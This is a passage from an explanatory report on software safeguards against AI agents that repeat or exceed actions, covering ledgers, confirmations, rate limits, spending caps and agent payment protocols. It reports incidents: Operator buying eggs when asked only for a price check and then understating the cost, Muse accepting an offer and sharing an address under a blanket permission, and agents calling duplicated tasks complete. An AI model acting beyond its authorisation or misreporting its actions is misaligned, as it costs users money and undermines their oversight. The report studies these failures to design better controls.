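The idempotency keys that Mansoor and colleagues propose wouldn't prevent repeat bookings in either case, even if every call was for the same restaurant and time. Each key is based partly on the agent's identity, so two sub-agents with separate identities would produce different keys. It is also based on the time period, so Tuesday's run would normally have a different key from Monday's.

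Both explanations follow from how such agents work, but there is less evidence for them than for retries. Li tested a single agent on one task at a time, so the simulation gives no rates for sub-agents or scheduled runs. Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent ran on a schedule, but nobody has linked that to its 500 messages.

### A ledger outside the model

All these duplicates would be easier to prevent if the agent's software kept its own ledger of actions, in a database that the model can read but can't edit. For the dinner request, it could work like this:

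1. When the user's request arrives, the software creates an entry for the goal "Saturday dinner" with a limit of one booking.
2. Before it sends any booking call for that goal, it checks the entry and marks it "in progress". The check and the mark form a single step, so two sub-agents can't both find the entry free.
3. If the restaurant confirms, the software records the confirmation number. If the call times out, it records the outcome as unknown.
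4. When another booking call arrives for the same goal, the software returns the existing entry to the model and doesn't contact a restaurant.

The ledger survives compaction, and every sub-agent and scheduled run can share it. It also doesn't depend on the model's own account of events, which is often wrong when an action has been repeated. In Li's main test, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. In 90% of them, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Users who read those reports would have had no reason to check for a second charge or table reservation.

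A ledger of completed actions is still not enough alone. Li tested a nearly perfect ledger by giving the software around the agent access to the true current state of every service. The share of faulted runs in which everything happened exactly once rose only from 72% to 80%, because even a complete list of finished actions leaves out requests still in progress. The share reached 87% when the software could also see those requests, and most of the remaining duplicates came from requests that the network delivered twice. It reached 99% when every action accepted an idempotency key and the software attached the keys automatically. This makes a strong case for using both a ledger and keys, since the key stops a second copy of the same request and the ledger stops a different request for the same goal.

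The ledger also needs a reliable way to match bookings made for the same goal. If the model writes the labels, it may file one booking under "Saturday dinner" and the next under "meal for six", and the software will find no match. It is safer for the software to assign the label once and pass it to every sub-agent and later run. A strict limit of one booking would block a user who wants a second table as a backup, so the user needs a way to raise the limit.

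Telling the model about such protections can make duplicates more common. Li added a safeguard and told the agent that the safeguard would check any identical retry before allowing it. When requests timed out while still in progress, GPT-6 Sol turned to the human operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Neither the check nor the model could detect that a request was still in progress. Li recommends attaching keys without telling the model, or telling it that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve the uncertainty.

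## Asking the user before acting

A ledger can show that the party already has a table, but only the user knows whether they want a second one. A *confirmation* requires the user to approve a described action before it takes effect. In the hypothetical dinner example, one confirmation before the second booking could have prevented all 239 extra tables if the user had read it.

### What a useful confirmation shows

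A confirmation for a purchase or booking should show the action, the recipient, the quantity, the total cost and whether the user can undo it. Before the second table, the software could display this:

> Should I book a table for six at Restaurant B on Saturday at 7:30 pm? You already have a table at Restaurant A for this dinner. If you miss both bookings, the fees come to $240. You can cancel for free until noon on Friday.

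The sentence about the existing table matters most, because without it the 240th booking would look as reasonable as the first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on how to arrange evidence when asking a user for confirmation, notes that an action may not itself contain the information the user needs to judge it.

Real confirmations often leave something out. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives an example from Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser. The agent has selected all the emails under a label in the user's Gmail account and asks whether to delete them. The question omits the number of emails and whether the user could get them back. A screenshot accompanies it, but a user who thinks the label holds 20 emails may not look closely enough to see that it holds 2,000.

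Coding agents also sometimes ask for approval without explaining what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved such a prompt. The prompt might show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A booking agent could similarly ask for permission to click "Continue" without saying that the click accepts a no-show fee.

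The prompt should also have a separate line on whether the user can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that toolmakers show in the prompt whether the user can recover from the action. For a restaurant booking, the prompt should include the cancellation deadline, because canceling may be free on Thursday but cost $120 on Saturday.

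### A model told to ask

The simplest way to get a confirmation is to tell the model to ask for one. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes OpenAI's instructions to Operator, from a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained. OpenAI told Operator to ask just before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, an appointment or a message, but not before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

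Asking just before the final step is sensible, because the price is settled and nothing has been bought or booked yet. But the model has to recognise the final step. In the dinner example, a model that treats the whole restaurant search as one task might not count any single booking as the final step.

In February 2025, Operator acted without first asking its user, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler. Fowler had told it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", he wrote in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, but did not think about the credit cards he had saved with those services, which Operator could then use.

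Operator found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs: $13.19 for the eggs, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag.

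Fowler had authorised only a price check, and Operator never asked him before buying. It reported the purchase afterwards and gave the total as $19.68, almost $12 too low, an error Fowler attributes to a checkout screen that obscured some of the fees. If Operator had asked first, it might have quoted the same wrong price. The software should therefore take the total from the shop's final bill, not from the model's summary.

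OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case was not the only one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* relies only on Fowler's report, but OpenAI's admission makes the case better supported than most. The agent made only one purchase, but it exceeded its instructions in the kind of action it took, by treating a question about price as an order to buy.

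### How often agents ask

In January 2025, before the egg delivery, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and reported 94%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0% for Operator's successor and adds that this is an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors.

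| Agent | Published | Asked when it should have | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o version | January 2025 | 92% | Not given separately |
| Operator, o3 version | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% |

The 100% figures are reassuring about purchases, though they come from OpenAI's own test tasks. A restaurant booking without a deposit may not count as a financial transaction, so the overall rate may be more relevant to it.

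These are old models, and OpenAI has kept testing whether newer ones ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on confirmations during computer use, as do the cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, slightly below the earlier 100%, but the tests may differ, so this doesn't establish a decline.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviour include "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a habit OpenAI had found in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. A developer that discourages needless questions has to make sure the model still asks the necessary ones.

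For a runaway bulk action, how often an agent asks on average matters less than whether its lapses are independent. If it skips 8% of its questions at random, it will make two bookings in a row without asking only 0.08² = 0.64% of the time, so the user would hear about the extra tables almost at once. But if it has misread "make sure" as permission to book anything, it will probably skip the question every time. A 92% average could come from either pattern.

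### Software that withholds the call

A more reliable method takes the decision to ask away from the model. For a booking, it works like this:

1. The model produces a booking call, as usual.
2. The software holds the call and contacts nobody.
3. It fills in the confirmation from the call's own fields, the restaurant's terms and the ledger of earlier bookings.
4. If the user approves, the software sends exactly that call. If the user refuses, it sends nothing and tells the model so.

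The model can't skip the question by forgetting an instruction, because the call doesn't run until the user answers. The word "exactly" in step 4 also matters, because if the model could change the party size or the restaurant after the approval, it could make a booking the user hadn't agreed to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work by Wang (2026) showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that the software executes.

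The software also needs a rule for what to do when the user doesn't respond. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, notes that OpenAI's agent needs the user's input to check out a cart but can sometimes go ahead with other things without a response. For consequential actions, the software should treat silence as a refusal.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to reach the goal after a user denies a permission request. This is helpful if the user objected only to that step, but it can feel like overreach if they objected to the goal itself. For example, a user who rejects a table at Restaurant B may soon get a request to approve one at Restaurant C. A good prompt would therefore offer two ways to refuse, such as "not this restaurant" and "no more tables".

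Withholding a tool call is harder when the agent works through a browser. Operator had no separate tool for buying eggs. It bought them by clicking on a web page, so the software would have had to recognise which click committed the money. Putting the stop where the payment happens is easier, as OpenAI's 2026 wallet for agents does. Meta's agent Muse connects to the internet through a separate system, Sentinel, that distinguishes reading from writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. A free booking involves no payment for the wallet to stop, but the agent still has to send data to the restaurant's website, so a stop on writing could catch it.

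Operator had one such safeguard, a "watch mode" that paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI used it for email and other sites where mistakes could have serious consequences, but evidently not for Instacart, since Operator completed the order after Fowler had walked away.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Software could stop every action, but the user would soon regret handing over the task. Let q be the probability that the user doesn't want an action, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, and a the cost of interrupting the user. Acting without asking costs qL on average. Asking costs a, if we assume for now that the user always spots an unwanted action. The agent should therefore ask when

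qL > a.

Suppose a booking has a 2% chance (q) of incurring a $120 no-show fee for six (L), and the cost of asking the user is $5 (a). Most of that $5 is for the distraction and the delay while the agent waits, since ten seconds of reading is worth only a few cents to most people. The expected loss from one booking is 0.02 × $120 = $2.40. This is less than $5, so the agent books without asking.

Every later booking passes the same test if the software evaluates it separately. After 240 bookings, the total expected loss is 240 × $2.40 = $576, and the software has not asked the user anything. The software should add up the expected losses from everything the agent has done since the user last approved something, including the action it is about to take.

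| Bookings since the last approval | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.40 | No |
| 2 | $4.80 | No |
| 3 | $7.20 | Yes |

With a running total, the agent asks the user before making the third booking. In the dinner example, that is one booking too late, because the calculation keeps q, the chance that the user doesn't want the booking, at 2%. This may be reasonable for the first table, which the user asked for, but q is far higher once the party has a table. If q is 90%, the second booking has an expected loss of 0.9 × $120 = $108, and the agent should ask before making it. The software has to know about the first booking to raise q in time, which is another reason to keep a ledger.

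The loss also depends on whose losses are counted. If L is instead the restaurant's loss on an empty table, which is $150 or more, then even with a constant q of 2%, two bookings have an expected loss of at least $6, so the assistant would ask earlier, before booking the second table.

OpenAI's early tests give a rough idea of a realistic q. A version of Operator without safeguards made 13 mistakes on 100 prompts that resembled expected use. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. That 5% rate would justify asking about even one $120 booking, since 0.05 × $120 = $6. The sample is small, though, and newer agents probably make fewer such mistakes.

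Under the rule, the assistant should clearly have asked before buying the eggs. Fowler had requested only a search, so the chance that he didn't want a purchase was close to 100%, and the expected loss was close to $31.43.

### 240 questions or one

If the software asks about every booking and the user needs ten seconds to answer each question, 240 questions take 40 minutes. The diner would not sit through them all, because he or she would notice the problem at the second question. But users who do want many actions, such as a couple who ask an agent to invite 240 wedding guests, would lose the full 40 minutes.

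For bulk actions, it is better to ask one question about the whole plan, such as "Send this invitation to the 240 people on your guest list?" If the user asks for a dinner reservation, the agent could propose to book only one table for six, between seven and eight o'clock, with a no-show fee of no more than $20 a head. By approving this plan, the user specifies the number of tables, which the original request left out. The software can then compare each call with the plan and hold any that goes beyond it, so the agent would need a new approval to book a second table.

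However, a user who is asked only once can miss a mistake. The couple might approve 240 invitations without noticing that one is addressed to a former employer with the same surname as an uncle. Checking each name for ten seconds would take the same 40 minutes as before. The software could reduce this work by listing doubtful entries first, such as names that match more than one contact. Mistakes in a batch can also be large, and two of Operator's five serious errors were bulk changes to email labels.

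### The keyboard and "Allow Always"

Muse asked for permission, but a user still ended up with a sale he hadn't approved. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tried the agent in late September 2026, a few weeks after its launch. He listed a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

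EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes a seller who had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location. When the agent offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission to send Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always". He expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, but later learned that the permission covered a reply template containing the address.

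Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and sent him the address. According to screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27, he received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. He left at 9:38 without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer from Robb's account, and Robb learned of the visit only late that night.

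The price is uncertain. NDTV Profit reports a listing at CA$15, while Mint reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600. That offer is hard to reconcile with the listing or with Robb's complaint that the agent had agreed to a "lowball price".

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". This is probably true in the sense he meant, since Robb had permitted the agent to send messages. But the agent used some of those messages to accept an offer, disclose an address and set up a meeting with a stranger. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it.

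The permission covered sending Marketplace replies, but Robb cared about what the replies said. Answering "does it still work?" and telling a stranger where to come tonight use the same kind of tool call, but the user could lose much more from the second. Muse has separate checks for sending email and making purchases, but neither applied to a Marketplace reply. A clearer prompt would have stated that the agent could accept offers and give out the address without asking again. According to Robb, Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

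For another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. The standing permission doesn't explain this mistake, which Meta acknowledged. Software could have caught it by comparing the price in the draft reply with the stored minimum.

The case is fairly well documented, since Robb published screenshots and Meta discussed the records with him. The only harm was a wasted evening and a bad rating. The Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from SMARTmania, adds that the two men cleared up the misunderstanding and the buyer came back to buy something else. Robb noted that it could have been much worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

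Robb told the agent to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it said it would. Unless Meta's software also enforces the new rule, this is the same kind of safeguard that failed with the eggs. Summer Yue had also told her agent to confirm before acting, and it deleted her emails anyway.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to confirmations is that people stop reading them. Of 16 AI agent users questioned before an experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. If these habits are typical, Robb's choice was ordinary. But the sample was tiny and came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Even if it had been random, the true share of people who dismiss prompts this way could be between about 57% and 93%.

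The study of damaged files also suggests that asking too many questions can lead users to turn them all off. In 80 of its 290 reports, the agent had acted under automatic approval, for instance because the user had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

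A long record of approvals can also mislead a developer. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Software that relaxed its checks after 50 approvals in a row might be doing so because the user was bored.

Inattention changes the asking rule. Let d be the share of unwanted actions that the user catches when asked. A question then prevents an expected loss of only dqL, so it is worth asking when

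dqL > a.

Suppose only careful readers catch anything, so d = 3/16. With the earlier numbers, 11 bookings give 11 × $2.40 × 3/16 = $4.95, and 12 give $5.40, so asking first becomes worthwhile before the twelfth booking instead of the third. This estimate is too pessimistic, since someone who skims may still notice the words "you already have 11 tables", and a careless click also costs the user less than $5.

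The same arithmetic casts doubt on an early figure from OpenAI, which reported that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes put in front of them to achieve that reduction, unless other safeguards also reduced the risk. If users catch only 3 in 16 (d = 3/16), the reduction would be about 17%.

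Asking more questions also lowers d, because users who are often prompted about harmless steps come to expect that prompts are harmless and give the next one less attention. The simple rule counts a cost of $5 for each interruption but omits this effect on later questions, so the right threshold is somewhat higher than $5.

### Batches, tiers and expiring permissions

Designers have proposed several ways for agents to ask less often while users keep control. One, usually called batching, is to ask the user about a whole plan at once. This works well when the agent can list its actions in advance, but less well for a negotiation like Robb's, where the next step depends on the buyer's reply.

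*Risk tiers* reserve questions for serious actions. OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by the harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. The agent could search for shoes without asking, had to ask before buying them and was not allowed to buy stocks. Meta's executives acknowledged that asking about every small action can lead users to approve requests reflexively, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to continue with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

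Tiers based on the kind of action don't catch excessive quantities. A free restaurant booking would reasonably go in the low tier, but each of the next 239 bookings would go there too. The software needs to move an action up a tier as the count rises, which the running total does. Robb's case shows the other weakness, which is that one kind of action can include both harmless and serious examples.

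*Expiring permissions* limit how long a standing permission lasts. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approval of one action from approval for a session or longer. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can cover a particular task, service, transaction or period. A time limit alone is weak protection against a fast agent. The dinner agent made its 240 bookings in two hours, so a two-hour permission would have covered all of them, while a permission that ended with the first confirmed booking would have covered only that one.

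People seem willing to grant narrower permissions if the software offers them. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that lets users choose how broad a permission to grant. The 16 participants chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts. In three of the nine tasks, they could also write a rule in plain language, such as one against sending a tax form to others, and ConLeash enforced it while they worked with a real agent. The tasks involved files, computer commands and messages, but the same method would suit a rule such as "never hold more than one table for the same evening".

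*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) explores reusable rules of this sort with people without a professional software background. The rules describe consequences instead of commands and can either settle a later decision or send it back to the user. The simulated agent goes beyond the original request on its own initiative, as the dinner agent does. The paper also cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For instance, someone who lets an agent book restaurants freely during a business trip may not want it to do so at home.

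### Automatic checks before an action

Software can check some things before an action without asking anyone. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested such checks on shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and code edits, but not on purchases or bookings.

For commands, the checker tested whether the syntax was valid, whether the program existed and whether it accepted the options given. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands in a set of 9,930, but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program-name checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Althoubi therefore proposes letting these two checks block a command, while a doubtful option only produces a warning. A typical check took under three milliseconds, too short a delay for the user to notice.

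The results for code edits may also apply to bookings. When an edit identified its target by line number, and someone had since added or removed a line above it, the edit damaged the wrong part of the file 99.1% of the time without producing an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced either found that text or failed visibly. Similarly, an agent that tells a booking site to reserve "the third result" may get a different restaurant if the list has changed, whereas a call that names the restaurant, date and time would fail if nothing matched those details.

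A booking service could also check automatically that the date exists, the restaurant is open and the party size is allowed. It could do this on every call, which no user would do. But Althoubi's checker tests only whether software can carry out an action as written, not whether anyone wants it, so checks of this kind would have passed all 240 dinner bookings.

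## Limits on the number, speed and cost of actions

Each of the 240 bookings in the invented dinner example was valid on its own, and an inattentive user might have approved every one. A limit on the number of bookings doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention, because software can stop at three tables without assessing the restaurants.

### A token bucket for bookings

A *rate limit* caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. One common design is the *token bucket*. Suppose the bucket holds three tokens and regains one an hour:

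1. The bucket starts full, with three tokens.
2. When the model produces a booking call, the software looks for a token. If there is one, it removes the token and sends the call.
3. If the bucket is empty, the software blocks the call and tells the model.
4. Every hour the software adds a token, unless the bucket already holds three.

With a capacity of B tokens and r tokens returned per hour, a run of T hours can make at most

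B + rT

bookings. For the dinner agent's two hours, that is 3 + 1 × 2 = 5 instead of 240. If the party uses one table and the other four all carry the $120 no-show fee, the user loses $480. On the same pessimistic assumption, the 239 extra tables in the original example would have cost $28,680.

The bucket allows short bursts, so a user who wants lunch, dinner and a backup doesn't have to wait. But it only slows a persistent agent. An assistant that runs every half hour from Monday to Friday could still make 123 bookings (3 + 120). The software should also discard blocked calls instead of queuing them. A queue would release the dinner agent's other 235 bookings at one an hour for almost ten days.

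A cap on *open* bookings, meaning those the user holds at the same time, limits the user's loss however long the agent runs. With a cap of three, the user loses at most 2 × $120 = $240. An agent could still book hundreds of restaurants under this cap by cancelling one table each time it books another. Using both limits prevents most of this.

Neither limit depends on the size of an order, so a single order for 6,000 napkins would use one token. The settings also have to suit the task. The dinner bucket would have allowed 51 supplier orders in 48 hours, so all ten from Mona, the café agent, would have gone through. A bucket with one token, returned once a day, would have allowed at most three in that time.

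### Spending caps

A cap of $50 per purchase would let through 240 purchases of $49 each, at a total cost of $11,760. A cumulative cap prevents this by adding up what the agent has already spent. If S is the total so far, c the price of the next purchase and C the cap, the software allows the purchase only if

S + c ≤ C.

With a $200 spending cap, the agent can make four purchases of $49, and the software blocks the fifth. The period matters as much as the amount, because a $200 daily cap allows $6,000 in a 30-day month. For a single request, a cap on the whole task is safer than a daily cap.

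A spending cap can miss no-show fees because the agent pays nothing when it books. The software can account for them by reserving the possible fee in advance. Under a $300 cap, two bookings with $120 no-show fees reserve $240, and the software blocks a third because it would bring the total to $360. Bookings with no charge or no-show fee reserve nothing, so only a limit on the number of bookings restrains them.

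Users can set a simple cap on an agent's total spending themselves. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, head of the identity-verification company Nametag, advises giving the agent its own checking account with a limited balance. The bank then enforces the cap, as long as the account doesn't allow overdrafts.

### Unusual quantities and repeated failures

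A quantity check compares an order with what the user normally needs. For supplies, a useful measure is the number of days the order will last. Mona's 6,000 napkins were about 600 days' supply. A rule that stops any order above 60 days' supply would have blocked that order but allowed a pack of 500.

The threshold has to vary by product. For someone who eats two eggs a day, 72 eggs are 36 days' supply, so the napkin rule would allow the order even though some eggs might spoil. The check also has to count goods already on order, or an agent could pass it by making ten normal-sized purchases. Since people sometimes want unusual quantities, the software should prompt the user to confirm an order that fails the check rather than refuse it.

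Another safeguard halts the agent after several failures in a row and hands the task to a person. This would have helped with the accounting agent that made 15,000 calls over one bad record. A single success resets the count, so the software should also track the share of recent calls that failed. The halt should last until a person lifts it, because a scheduled restart could begin the same loop with a fresh count.

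This safeguard would do nothing in the dinner example, where every booking succeeds.

### Holds that lapse

A merchant can also make an agent's actions provisional. For example, a restaurant can hold a table for 15 minutes, then release it unless the user has approved the booking. Card payments work similarly, in that an authorisation reserves the money and a later step collects it.

A hold gives the user a few minutes to think without losing the table, and if they never look at the request, there is no booking and no fee. However, other diners can't book a table while it is held. An agent that places a 15-minute hold every 30 seconds keeps 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 tables out of use at any moment. That is much better than 239 empty tables on Saturday night, but still a reason to cap the number of holds.

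### One limit for all agents, outside the model

Suppose a main agent splits the dinner request among three sub-agents, each with its own three-token bucket. Together they can make 3 × 5 = 15 bookings in two hours, and the main agent could start more sub-agents. All the agents should therefore share one bucket assigned to the user's goal. As with the ledger, the software has to check for a token and remove it in one step.

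The limit should be enforced outside the model, because the model may lose or disregard an instruction such as "make no more than three bookings". An agent that can edit files on the user's computer might also change a limit stored in a settings file.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol requires the checks to run in *deterministic* code, ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. The documentation suggests keeping the agent's signing key behind such code, which would examine each proposed purchase before signing it.

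A limit on one tool may also fail if the agent has another way to act, as Operator did when it switched grocery services. An agent whose booking tool stops working could try the restaurant's website instead, so the limit has to cover both.

### Who can enforce a limit

The agent's software, the payment provider and the merchant each have different information.

| Enforcer | What it can count | What it misses |
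|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Every tool call for the task, including free bookings | Actions by the user's other assistants; browser clicks it doesn't recognise as commitments |
| The payment provider | Every charge to the account, from any agent and at any shop | Free bookings; instructions that the agent's software never passed on |
| The merchant or booking platform | Repeat orders in its own system | Orders placed elsewhere |

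If each of the 240 restaurants in the dinner example received one ordinary booking for six, none of them could have detected the problem alone. OpenTable can block overlapping reservations because it handles bookings for many restaurants, but it has no record of tables booked through Resy.

The agent's software is the best place for the first limit, since only it has both the request and the full list of actions. But it is also the layer most likely to be faulty when an agent runs away, and the user can often loosen its settings. A payment provider's cap still works if either happens. Free bookings don't go through a payment provider, so the only other limits on them are the platforms' own rules.

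### How AP2 encodes limits

AP2 records the user's permission in a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the agent can do. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers the money, and the payment companies verify that one. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence works broadly like this:

1. The agent drafts a set of limits. A screen that no AI model controls shows them to the user, who approves them. This creates a pair of *open* mandates.
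2. The agent puts together a basket, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
3. The agent creates *closed* mandates for that exact basket and signs them with its own key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies compare the closed mandates with the open ones and refuse the purchase if it breaks a limit.

AP2 sets spending limits in a *Payment Mandate*, which can specify a minimum and maximum for each payment, a total budget, permitted payees and a range of payment dates. The mandate itself can also expire. In a worked example, the mandate permits up to $200 at one merchant within one hour, and the agent buys a pair of sneakers for $199.

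AP2 can also limit the number of transactions. A recurrence rule sets how often the agent can reuse a mandate and, optionally, the maximum number of times. AP2's example is monthly payments with a maximum of 12. Without that maximum, a mandate that allows payments "on demand" within a budget of $1,000 would permit 240 purchases of $4 each, for a total of $960.

A payment passes if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", but it is slightly ambiguous whether that count includes the payment under review. If a programmer counts only earlier payments, a maximum of one lets a second payment through, since 1 ≥ 1. Including the payment under review prevents this. One extra payment is a small error when the limit is 12, but it doubles the user's order when the limit is one.

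A mandate without a recurrence rule seems to be meant for one purchase. The agent must not present a mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. AP2 places this duty on the agent itself, including its "non-deterministic portion", the language model. Payment companies must check any limit written into the mandate, but rejecting overlapping attempts is optional. An explicit maximum of one is therefore probably safer than relying on the default, if the software counts correctly.

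The checkout mandate can fix the quantity in a basket. In the documentation's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails. A rule like this would stop an order of 72 eggs if the user had asked for 12, but it applies to one basket at a time. AP2 doesn't yet let an agent split such an order across several checkouts, and according to the documentation, any extension would have to deal with duplicate orders.

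AP2 sets no maximum on how many mandates a user can approve, so a runaway series of purchases would need either one badly drafted mandate or many careless approvals. The protocol is built for payments, so a free restaurant booking would presumably fall outside it. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as one table per evening. A merchant whose software doesn't recognise a new limit has to treat it as failed and refuse the sale.

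### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

The payment system that OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe handles each purchase separately. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer chooses a saved card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details and an *allowance* to the merchant's payment company. That company returns a token that stands in for the card and works only within the allowance. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, who uses it to collect payment.

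The allowance must name a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* also requires a reason, for which the only permitted value is "one_time", so each token covers one purchase. But no field counts purchases across tokens, so an agent that obtained 240 tokens could make 240 purchases without violating any single allowance.

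The protocol includes an error message for too many requests, but the company that runs the service sets the limit, probably to protect its servers rather than a shopper's budget. A busy payment company might well handle 240 requests in two hours without a problem.

Stripe's version, the shared payment token, keeps a running total of the money collected. The example token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a maximum of $10 and expires after 24 hours. Stripe deactivates a token once it reaches its maximum, and the agent's side can revoke it earlier.

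How well such a token protects the user depends on its maximum. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total. This protects the user from a merchant who charges more than the agreed price, but not from an agent that agrees to the wrong purchase. If Operator had bought its unwanted eggs this way, the maximum would have been $31.43 and the payment would have gone through.

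Stripe also notifies the agent's side whenever a seller uses a token. A developer could count these notices, halt the agent after the second one and revoke any unused tokens. The count would come from Stripe's records rather than the model's account of what it had bought.

| System | Amount | Merchant | Expiry | Number of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Range per payment; optional total budget | Optional list of payees | Optional, and recommended to be short | Optional maximum per mandate |
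| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Maximum per token | One | Required | One purchase per token; no limit across tokens |
| Stripe's shared payment token | Maximum per token, against money collected | One | Set for each token | No count field |

### The card networks

Mastercard and Google have introduced a framework called Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of the consumer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. A biometric check, such as a fingerprint, links the record to the person. Mastercard has published the specification openly and intends it to work on other payment networks.

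A draft published by the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes limits similar to those in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It lists permitted merchants and items for the checkout, and payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence for the payment. Recurrence is the closest of these to a limit on the number of actions.

Visa and Mastercard also issue tokens made for agents. Viraj Gupta of Stripe, quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, describes a token "scoped to the customer's intent" that an agent can use with any participating seller. This is convenient, but the token lacks the limit of one that works with only a single seller. The card network verifies each use, so it could count purchases across sellers. Gupta does not say whether a customer's intent includes a number of purchases.

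### A gap in the evidence

In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's developer and the payment service all have accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel argues that AP2 could carry much of the missing evidence, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how to retrieve it.

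The AP2 specification explains how to verify the signed records in a dispute, but it doesn't cover how to use them to resolve the dispute, or how to retain and retrieve them. It adds that automatic retrieval would be very useful. These exclusions are reasonable for a technical standard, since a file format can't determine who is liable, but they leave the user without a remedy.

Google's system, AP2, could prevent a purchase the user didn't approve, so the headline's claim that it is "no help" goes too far. A user who asked only for a search would have no reason to sign a mandate, and a merchant that follows AP2 must refuse to complete a sale without one. This protection is lost if the shop also accepts ordinary orders through a saved login and card, which is how Operator bought the eggs.

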